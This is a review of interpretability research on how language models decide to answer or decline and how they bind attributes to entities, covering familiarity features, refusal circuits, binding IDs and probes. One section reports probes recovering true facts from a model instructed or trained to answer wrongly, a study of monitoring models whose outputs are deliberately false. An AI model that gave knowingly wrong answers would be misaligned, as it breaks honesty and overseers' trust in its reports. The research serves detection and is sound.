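Strong associations can put a wrong answer ahead of the right one, but developers train chat models to decline some questions they can't answer, so "I don't know" competes with every candidate answer. Declining requires a *gate*, an internal signal that releases, replaces or withholds a candidate answer. The most studied gate responds to whether the model recognises the entity in the question.

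### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for this gate in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

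They then used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the last token of each name into features. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. To find features that work for any kind of entity, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types.

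The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". An unknown-entity feature is active on the unknown player "Wilson Brown", on "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These features don't simply track how predictable a word is, since their correlation with the token's probability was below 0.07 in all three models. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53–76% of titles and the known-entity feature for 6–22%. The signal is useful but far from perfect, although some of those titles may have been in the training data.

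Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect refusals by steering the chat versions of the models on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of them, for every entity type. It also made the model refuse a question about where LeBron James was born. When the researchers edited the weights so that no component could write to that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply.

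The known-entity feature had a weaker effect. Strengthening it reduced refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama. In one example, though, Gemma normally refused to give Wilson Brown's date of birth, but with the feature strengthened it answered that he was a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. The refusal experiments on Gemma 2 2B added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, so these directions may have less effect in normal use.

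The features also affect recall. Some of the attention heads that extract attributes from a name attend to the name more when the model knows the entity. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. The reduction was unreliable in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity feature beat only one of ten random features.

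The definition of "known" matters most for conflation, because a player can count as known when the model gets the birth year and team right, even if it can't recall the birthplace. The features therefore indicate that the model can recall something about the entity, but not necessarily the fact in question.

### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar gate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The Anthropic researchers built a more interpretable stand-in for the model by replacing its MLPs with 30 million features. They could then trace which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt. To test a trace, they changed those features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as predicted.

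When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude answers that it can't find a record of him. Features related to sport push towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

When the prompt names Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude outputs "Basketball". Strengthening these features in the Batkin prompt made Claude output an apparently random sport, including chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

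The gate misfires when Claude is asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

1. The "can't answer" features start out active, as in any conversation.
2. Karpathy's name activates several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's name does.
3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" group, although the model doesn't confidently know a paper he wrote.
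4. The model still has to produce a title. It names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write.

Two more results support this account. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became active again and Claude eventually refused. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the known-answer features were inactive and Claude declined, but it invented an answer when the researchers activated those features.

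The Karpathy answer is a conflation because it credits him with a paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. But Lindsey and colleagues don't report separately asking Claude who wrote the paper, so the example doesn't show that Claude had that information and failed to use it.

Their evidence also has gaps. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. The Karpathy case shows that a familiar name can keep Claude from refusing even when it doesn't know the answer, but not how often this happens.

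### The gate in newer models

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found a stronger version of the steering effect in Gemma 4 12B. Adding a single familiarity direction at one layer raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known Polish entities and lowered them from 73% to zero for unknown ones. Gemma 2 2B had responded much more to the unknown-entity feature than to the known-entity one, but the Gemma 4 result shows that this imbalance isn't a general property of the gate.

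A model can have the familiarity signal without any mechanism that uses it to withhold an answer. Of the twelve models in that study, only Gemma 4 12B refused questions unprompted, although probes could tell real names from invented ones in all four model families. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family. Each model answered a question about each of 42 famous athletes five times. The last two columns of the table count the athletes for whom all five answers were correct, by a strict standard and by one that allowed harmless omissions.

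| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model rarely described the famous athletes without error. The small models often identified a person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models refused twice and hedged once.

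The evidence for current commercial models is behavioural. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names as belonging to a specific person. Models therefore still treat some invented names as familiar, but this result doesn't show whether these two have the circuit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A broader study covers other reasons for declining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Their unanswerable questions had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model writes its first token, they compare the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an abstention:

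$$\Delta = \max_{\text{answers}} z \;-\; \max_{\text{abstentions}} z$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit. A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a median of 5% of each model's attention heads and MLPs. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Moderately amplifying the late components cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Even extreme amplification did not eliminate the unwarranted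 answers.

However, removing the components that favour answering turned abstentions into answers much more often than it turned answers into abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

The order seems to be the reverse of that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal comes first and recognition suppresses it. This may be because the models differ, or because these questions mostly test for missing evidence rather than unfamiliar names. Either way, the study doesn't cover conflations, because it excludes wrong answers to answerable questions.

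### Why the gate should let conflations through

The model has surely encountered both musicians in the Clapton question many times, so a gate that tests familiarity should open for either name. None of the features described above checks whether an attribute belongs to the entity named, so nothing in the known mechanism would stop the model from answering a question about Clapton with a fact about Stewart.

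The commit–abstain margin can be the same whether the right or the wrong name leads. Suppose "Clapton" has a logit of 12, "Stewart", the right answer, has 10, and the best abstention has 7. The margin is 5. If the two names swap logits, the margin is still 5. Unless some other process raises the abstention's logit when the wrong name leads, the model answers equally readily in both cases.

This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave a model two familiar candidates and checked whether it knew the fact separating them. Scientist QA supports it indirectly. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 at high thinking still chose the wrong name on 5.1% of questions in which at least one scientist was in the top 1% by fame, compared with 10.9% of the others. The model presumably recognises such famous people nearly always, but it still made these errors. However, Scientist QA is a poor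 test of a gate between answering and declining, because it asks for one of two names and so leaves little room to decline.

Some evidence also counts against the inference. The known-answer features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so they may carry some information about whether the model has the particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature seems to represent uncertainty and might respond to a conflation even if the familiarity features don't.

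A direct test is possible with existing material. Tong and colleagues collected Scientist QA questions that Llama 3.1 8B often got wrong despite showing the relevant knowledge, and Ferrando and colleagues identified known-entity and unknown-entity features in the same model. Researchers could add an explicit option to decline, run the questions again, and record these features at both names. They would need to compare right and wrong answers about equally famous people, and include some questions with an invented name to confirm that the gate works in this format.

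If the gate depends only on whether the name is familiar, the features should respond to the invented names but separate right answers from conflations with an AUROC near 0.5, which is no better than chance. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature should then suppress right and wrong answers at similar rates. If the gate also depends on whether the fact belongs to the named entity, the model's tendency to decline should be stronger before a conflation than before a right answer, and strengthening the feature should suppress more wrong answers than right ones.

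### When detection does not produce refusal

Even if a model did represent a mismatch between an attribute and its owner, that signal would still have to affect what the model writes. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied this step in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the easier distinction between real and invented entities. They asked it 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

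To explain this, they compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that produces refusals. They built both from the vectors that raise the logits of particular words. The detection direction is the average vector for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones such as "Paris". The refusal direction is the average for words such as "cannot", minus the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions is 0.12, so a push along the detection direction moves the residual stream only 12% as far along the refusal direction.

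The exact angle deserves less weight than it may seem to, because the word lists overlap. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", while "It" is raised by one and lowered by the other. The detection lists have five words each and the refusal lists have four. If all the word vectors had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the overlap alone would give

$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}}\approx 0.11,$$

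almost the measured value. Real word vectors aren't so tidy, but this could help explain why Galeone and colleagues found similar cosines, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models, and nearly the same value before and after Gemma's chat training.

Their broader result doesn't depend on the word lists. A second detection direction, the difference between average activations for invented and real entities, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Steering along this detection direction made the model refuse less. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature for invented names at layer 22 had no effect on refusals.

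That last result seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues, who made the same model refuse almost every time by strengthening an unknown-entity feature. The choice of layer probably explains the difference. Their feature acts in the middle of the network, before heads in layers 18 and 20 extract attributes from the name. By layer 22 of 26, that extraction has mostly happened. So a direction that detects unfamiliar names as well as theirs may still not control refusal.

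### A partial repair by rotation

Galeone and colleagues tried to connect detection with refusal by rotating the first direction towards the second:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\text{refuse}\perp}$$

Here $d_{\text{refuse}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction. They chose $\theta = 15°$, which gives weights of 0.97 and 0.26, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream on 115 new questions.

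| Questions | Number | Outcome | No steering | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 30 | Refused | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible invented events and people | 30 | Refused | 13% | 60% |
| Well-known real entities | 25 | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real entities | 20 | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real entities with invented-sounding names | 10 | Correct | 60% | 60% |

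Only one of the 55 real questions produced a false positive, and it was about Hieronymus Bosch's painting *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. That is a rate of 1.8%, though with so few questions the true rate could be as high as about 10%. A weaker push caused no false positives but raised refusals to only 57% and 33% for the two invented groups.

It isn't clear that the rotation itself produced the effect, because the larger test compared the rotated direction with no steering, not with the unrotated detection direction. In an earlier trial on 20 easier invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

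Galeone and colleagues also report that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar angle and refused every question about an invented entity, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40%. They also studied whether Gemma wraps data in formatting marks, a behaviour that steering controls completely. There too, a detection direction built from activations was nearly at right angles to the controlling direction. The two behaviours differed in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector, with an AUROC of about 1.0 for formatting and about 0.7 for invented entities.

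The largest model examined, with 9 billion parameters, had a similar angle but resisted the same steering, so the repair may not carry over to larger models. The invented entities are also a much easier target than conflations, where every name is real. In the larger test, the model gave wrong answers to four of the ten questions about real entities with invented-sounding names, and the rotated direction did not change that number.

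## How does a model track which attribute belongs to which entity in a prompt?

Models can also conflate entities when the prompt states every fact they need. To answer "Where does Greg live?" after the prompt "Greg lives in Italy; Anna lives in Peru", a model has to bind "Greg" to "Italy" and not to "Peru". Knowing which words occurred isn't enough, because "Greg lives in Peru; Anna lives in Italy" contains the same words.

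Researchers who read a model's activations face the same problem. If the sparse autoencoder features for Greg, Anna, Italy and Peru are all active, that list fits both prompts equally well. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives an example in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active and the system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To tell which, researchers need to identify the proposition that joins the concepts.

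### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model labels each pair as it reads. It adds one tag to the activations at "Greg" and a matching tag at "Italy", then a different matching set at "Anna" and "Peru". To answer the question, it finds the country whose tag matches Greg's. They call these tags *binding IDs* and describe them as vectors that the model simply adds:

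$$\text{entity: } f_E(e)+b_E(k)\qquad\qquad\text{attribute: } f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the person, $f_A(a)$ represents the country, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two matching tags for pair $k$.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, an open model from 2023, with two-person prompts like the one about Greg and Anna. The table describes their interventions using that example.

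| Intervention | Predicted answer for Greg | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activations at "Italy" with those at "Japan", taken from the first pair of another prompt | Japan, which has the first pair's tag | As predicted, and the other person's answer stayed the same |
| Exchange the positions of the two countries' activations, leaving their contents alone | Italy | Little change |
| Exchange only the tags, either of the two countries or of the two people | Peru | Accuracy on the original pairing fell from 99–100% to 0–3% |
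| Exchange the tags of both the countries and the people | Italy, because the exchanges cancel out | 97–99% accuracy |
| Make the same changes with random vectors of equal length | Italy | 97–100% accuracy |

The tag exchange is the most direct test. The researchers averaged the difference between second-pair and first-pair activations over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular names and countries and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this vector at one country and subtracting it at the other reversed the model's answers.

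The tags also share a *subspace*, a small set of directions within the much larger space of activations. In LLaMA 13B, new combinations of existing tags usually worked as tags if the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. When they were close, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. Tags transfer between tasks. On prompts with three pairs, tags measured on sentences about favourite fruits gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags measured on the task itself and 33% for guessing.

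The mechanism appeared only in the larger models of the two families tested. A model answering multiple-choice questions used a different mechanism, which linked each letter directly to the text of its option.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the subspace mainly encodes order, so a tag means something like "first" or "second". This is consistent with the experiment in which moving the activations had little effect, because the model has already written the order into the activations by then. "Italy" keeps its "first" label even when its activation is moved to a later position.

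### Three ways to find the answer

A label for order works well with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models combine this label with two other mechanisms. For example, a prompt might list eight people and the countries they live in: Greg (Italy), Anna (Peru), Omar (Japan), Lucy (Kenya), Ivan (Chile), Rosa (Egypt), Hugo (Nepal) and Mina (Spain), and end with the question "Where does Lucy live?"

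- The *positional mechanism* identifies Lucy's pair as the fourth and retrieves the country in the fourth pair.
- The *lexical mechanism* uses the name "Lucy" to retrieve the country that goes with it.
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the word "Kenya" itself, which leads the model back to that word in the list.

The reflexive mechanism helps with questions such as "Who lives in Kenya?" Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the activations at "Lucy" can't contain the country that follows, and the model can't search the names for one that carries "Kenya". Instead, it can copy a pointer to "Lucy" forward to "Kenya" and retrieve it there when the question mentions Kenya. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last.

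In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers patched the final token's residual stream from a second prompt into the original one. Suppose the original question is about Mina, who lives in Spain. The question in the second prompt is about Greg, who comes fourth in that prompt and lives in Nepal. After patching, the positional mechanism should favour Kenya (the fourth country in the original list), the lexical mechanism Italy (Greg's country in the original list), and the reflexive mechanism Nepal (the answer in the second prompt). If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer "Spain".

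They then fitted a formula to the results. The score for the answer in pair $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_L\,[i=i_L]+w_R\,[i=i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs favoured by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also supports neighbouring pairs, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each bracket equals 1 for the one pair its mechanism favours and 0 for all others. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ also vary with place.

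The next table uses invented weights. The positional term peaks at 2.0 on the fourth pair, the lexical term adds 3.0 and the reflexive term adds 1.0. The last three columns give the probability of each answer after a softmax over the eight scores.

| Pair | Positional score | Positional alone | All three favour Kenya | Conflict after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greg, Italy | 0.2 | 5% | under 1% | 50% |
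| 2. Anna, Peru | 0.6 | 8% | under 1% | 4% |
| 3. Omar, Japan | 1.5 | 19% | 1% | 9% |
| 4. Lucy, Kenya | 2.0 | 32% | 96% | 15% |
| 5. Ivan, Chile | 1.5 | 19% | 1% | 9% |
| 6. Rosa, Egypt | 0.6 | 8% | under 1% | 4% |
| 7. Hugo, Nepal | 0.2 | 5% | under 1% | 7% |
| 8. Mina, Spain | 0.0 | 4% | under 1% | 2% |

With the positional signal alone, the model would answer "Japan" or "Chile" more often than the correct answer, "Kenya". The lexical and reflexive signals are sharper and correct this error. In real models the signals interact. For instance, the lexical signal gets stronger when it favours a pair close to the one favoured by the positional signal, and weaker when it favours a pair close to the one favoured by the reflexive signal.

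### How strong is the evidence for the mixture?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine and the full set of ten tasks on two of the smaller models, and the pattern was consistent. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer after patching when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to a group in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near that position.

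The formula reproduced the probabilities of Gemma 2 2B's answers with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account, which puts all the probability on one group, scored 0.44. Spreading the probability evenly over the list scored higher, at 0.50, because a confident prediction in the wrong place scores lower than an even spread.

The patch could have carried over the finished answer, which would have the same effect as a reflexive pointer. To test this, the researchers used second prompts whose answer didn't appear in the original list. The model did not produce that answer, as we would expect if the patch contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model did produce it, so it had already retrieved the answer by that layer.

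Longer lists also contain more text, which could itself blur the positions, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal weakened too.

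### Why positions blur

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. Zhou measured how the residual stream at the end of the prompt changes when the question moves from one listed fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. When a question asks about the first fact in a new list, adding the average first-to-second change to the residual stream should make the model answer with the second fact. Across all such changes between positions in lists of four, the model gave the intended answer in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma 3 4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random vectors of equal length almost never produced the intended answer.

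The positions follow the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases where the two positions differed like this, the model's internal state was closer to the typical state for the fact's position than to the typical state for the name's position.

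In lists of up to eight facts, Zhou found that the representations of later positions lie closer together. If random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs the model's internal state, the chance of ending up nearer to one particular neighbour at distance $d$ is

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution. At $d=4\sigma$ the chance is about 2%, and at half that distance it is about 16%. The steering results fit this account. The vectors reached the first fact most reliably and middle facts less so, with a slight recovery at the end of most lists. Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order of mention and not by the name in the question. That is probably too strong for long lists, where, as Zhou accepts, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms also contribute.

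### Several facts about each entity

Real texts usually say more than one thing about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies passages that give, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at each attribute form a rough grid, with the order of the entities along one direction and the order of the relations along the other. When the researchers moved an activation into another cell, the model became less likely to give the original answer. Moving it along only the relation direction raised the logit of the same person's other attribute. A model could therefore confuse a person's birthplace with their current home, as well as with someone else's birthplace.

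Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that a model's internal states at the words describing one character also contain information about the previous character, in directions largely separate from those for the current one. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read Alice's height from the states at Bob's words. But when they asked Qwen3-32B to name the tall character, its answer depended only on the information at Alice's own words, and changing the copy at Bob's words had no effect. The model does use the copy for other purposes, such as identifying who came after Alice.

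This may explain why many models fail on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," where "food" has to support two pairings at once. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at saying who prepares or consumes what, though most models were almost perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded on the combined sentences. Stronger models may therefore bind differently, but Bogdan and Lindsey could test these two models only through their answers.

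### Which errors should we expect?

The mixture account predicts three patterns:

1. Wrong answers should often come from neighbouring pairs.
2. Errors should be most common in the middle of a list.
3. Errors should increase as the list gets longer.

The interventions support the first prediction as a description of the positional signal. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar blur in a task about the contents of boxes. An intervention there also raised the probabilities of neighbouring objects, with smaller increases for objects further away. But in an ordinary prompt the other mechanisms can correct this blur, so the model's errors may not show it.

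*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested recall with prompts that paired nouns with action words and then asked for one noun's partner. Recall fell as the number of pairs grew. With eight pairs and no filler, eight open models, mostly small or old, recalled between 27% and 96% of the partners, with a median of 54%. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of questions about eight pairs correctly, even with some filler before the question.

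A pair's position in the list also predicted errors, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.84 in seven models. However, wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than expected by chance. Recall was best at the start of the list and did not improve again at the end. The 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question could explain this, although the researchers did not isolate the filler's effect.

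The observed errors therefore support the third prediction and only part of the second. The first prediction failed, but this doesn't refute the full mixture, because Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the positional signal without the other two signals. It does mean we shouldn't expect to recognise an in-prompt conflation by checking whether the model chose an adjacent item. Recall rates also can't show whether the model lost the pairing or still held it but failed to retrieve it.

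### Does this apply to facts in the weights?

The Clapton question names two musicians, so a model could represent Clapton as the first and Stewart as the second. But the prompt never states which of them was associated with the All-Stars, so there is no position to retrieve that fact from and no word for a reflexive pointer to find. Feng and Steinhardt also distinguish binding in a prompt, which has to take place in the activations, from recalled associations, which come from the weights.

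Of the binding mechanisms, the lexical one is most similar to recall from weights, where attention heads also use a name to retrieve an attribute. None of these studies shows that the two processes use the same heads or subspace, and *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* leaves to future work how knowledge from the prompt interacts with knowledge from the weights.

Some answers require both binding and recall. In one of Feng and Steinhardt's tests, the prompt placed Alice in the capital of France, and the model had to name the city. It had to take "France" from the prompt and "Paris" from its weights, and swapping the tags made it name the other person's capital. A wrong city could therefore come from either a binding error or a recall error.

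On Scientist QA, models made few or no errors when the prompt included both people's profiles, so they seem to bind attributes reliably when there are only two entities. If so, the errors they make without the profiles should depend on how similar the two people are and how strongly each clue is associated with them. Most of these errors should also remain when the prompt lists the two names in the opposite order.

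## When a model mixes up pairings in its prompt, is the correct pairing still inside it?

If a prompt says Greg lives in Italy and the model answers Peru, the model may have lost the correct pairing, or it may still hold that pairing but fail to use it. Researchers test this by checking what probes decode from the model's internal states when its answer is wrong. If the correct pairing is still there, they might be able to use it to flag the error or even correct it. Prompts suit this test better than memorized facts because researchers know exactly what they told the model and can invent new pairings every time.

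### Reading whole statements from activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that output complete statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), not just the separate concepts. They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage gave a country, a food and an occupation for each of two people, so there were six statements to recover. The method has three steps:

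1. Separate probes check every token for a name, a country, a food or an occupation. The country probe has one direction for each of 16 countries, and picks the one that best matches the activation. If no match is strong enough, it outputs nothing.
2. A similarity score compares each attribute with each name, using only the binding subspace, where a name and its attribute carry matching tags.
3. Each attribute goes to the name with the highest score. If "Italy" scores 300 with "Greg" and −200 with "Anna" (invented numbers), the output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

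To find the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two people's tags by moving both to their midpoint. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one at the name and one at the attribute, that together made the model's answers more accurate. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to swap two people's countries in the model's answers. The similarity of tokens $s$ and $t$ is

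$$d(s,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sigma_i^2\,(u_i\cdot Z_s)(u_i\cdot Z_t)$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the two activations, $u_i$ is a direction in the subspace and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The score is high when both activations point the same way along the strongest directions.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted statements and the true ones, which is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either. If five of six predicted statements are right and the sixth names the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. The model's own score comes from asking it about each person directly.

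| Passages | Condition | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | Normal | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | Normal | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | Normal | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences | Told to "always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | Told to "always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | Told to "always answer the opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 |
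| Spanish stories | Trained further to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes' results barely changed when the instruction made the model's answers wrong. The probes look weaker by a stricter measure: they recovered all six statements for only 55% of the normal short stories, compared with 93% for the model's answers. The result depends on the binding subspace. When random directions replaced it, the overlap on template sentences fell to 0.33, the score for giving every attribute to the same person (three right out of six).

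These conditions are less like conflation than they may seem. A model told to answer the opposite presumably has to work out the right answer to avoid it, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find that answer. The same may be true of a model trained to answer wrongly.

A third test is closer to an ordinary mistake. The passages stated the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against the stereotype for that occupation. The model's answers were biased towards the stereotype. The pairings that Feng and colleagues read from the binding subspace were also biased, but much less so. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model binds attributes and how it answers questions about them. So in these cases the pairing inside the model is sometimes wrong too.

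The probes also work less well on more complicated text. With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third. Unusual word order also caused errors, as in "Greg and Anna are friends. The latter lives in Peru. The former lives in Italy." The probes got both pairings right in 44% of such passages. Random pairing would give 25%, and pairing by order of mention would give 0%. Requiring each country to be matched with a different person raised the figure to 76%.

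Chalmers points out that a system can represent a proposition as a belief, a goal or a mere supposition. So even when a probe accurately decodes LivesIn(Greg, Italy), this shows that the model represents what the passage said, but not that the model treats it as true.

### The right pairing behind a wrong answer

*Legible Failures* studies mistakes that models make without being told or trained to answer wrongly. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "lantern: repair", followed by 64 random tokens and a question in the form "The task for lantern is:". They drew new pairs for every prompt, so the models couldn't rely on what they had already learned about the nouns. The models' accuracy ranged from 11% to 98%.

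In each run, the researchers split 600 prompts into three groups of 200. They used the first group to train a probe at every layer to predict the right action word from the residual stream at the end of the question. They used the second to choose the best layer, and the third only for the results. A model has dozens of layers, so if they had picked the one that did best on the third group, its score would have been partly luck.

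They then examined the test prompts that the model got wrong. Guessing at random among the eight listed action words would be right 12.5% of the time. This baseline is strict because the probe has to choose from all 25 words in the pool. Two models made too few errors to measure. Across the other 14, the probe named the right word for about 32% of the errors on average, which is 19.6 percentage points above the baseline (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6).

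Some of those hits are luck. If the probe either reads the correct pairing or guesses at random among the eight listed words, it reads the pairing in about 22% of errors, because $0.22 + 0.78/8 \approx 0.32$. This is an average, so it doesn't show in which errors the model still contained the correct pairing. But a linear probe trained on about 16 examples per word may also miss pairings that are there.

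The probe's success varied widely between models. It recovered the right word for 65% of the errors in OPT-1.3B and 64% in Pythia-1.4B, but for less than 9% in the two smallest models. It tended to succeed more often in models that were better at the task (rank correlation 0.63). It might therefore work best on the errors of the two near-perfect models, but they made too few to tell.

### Changing only the question

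A probe could beat the baseline without decoding any pairing. For example, it might detect which action words are in the list and favour the most recent one. If most of the model's errors were on recent items, such a probe would score above chance on those errors.

To test for this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. The correct answer changes with the noun, so a probe that detects only the words in the list, or their order, gives the same answer every time and is right once in eight. Probe accuracy was above one in eight in 15 of the 16 models, and the average margin across all 16 was 0.371. The exception was Pythia-410M, where the probe had also done worse than the baseline on errors.

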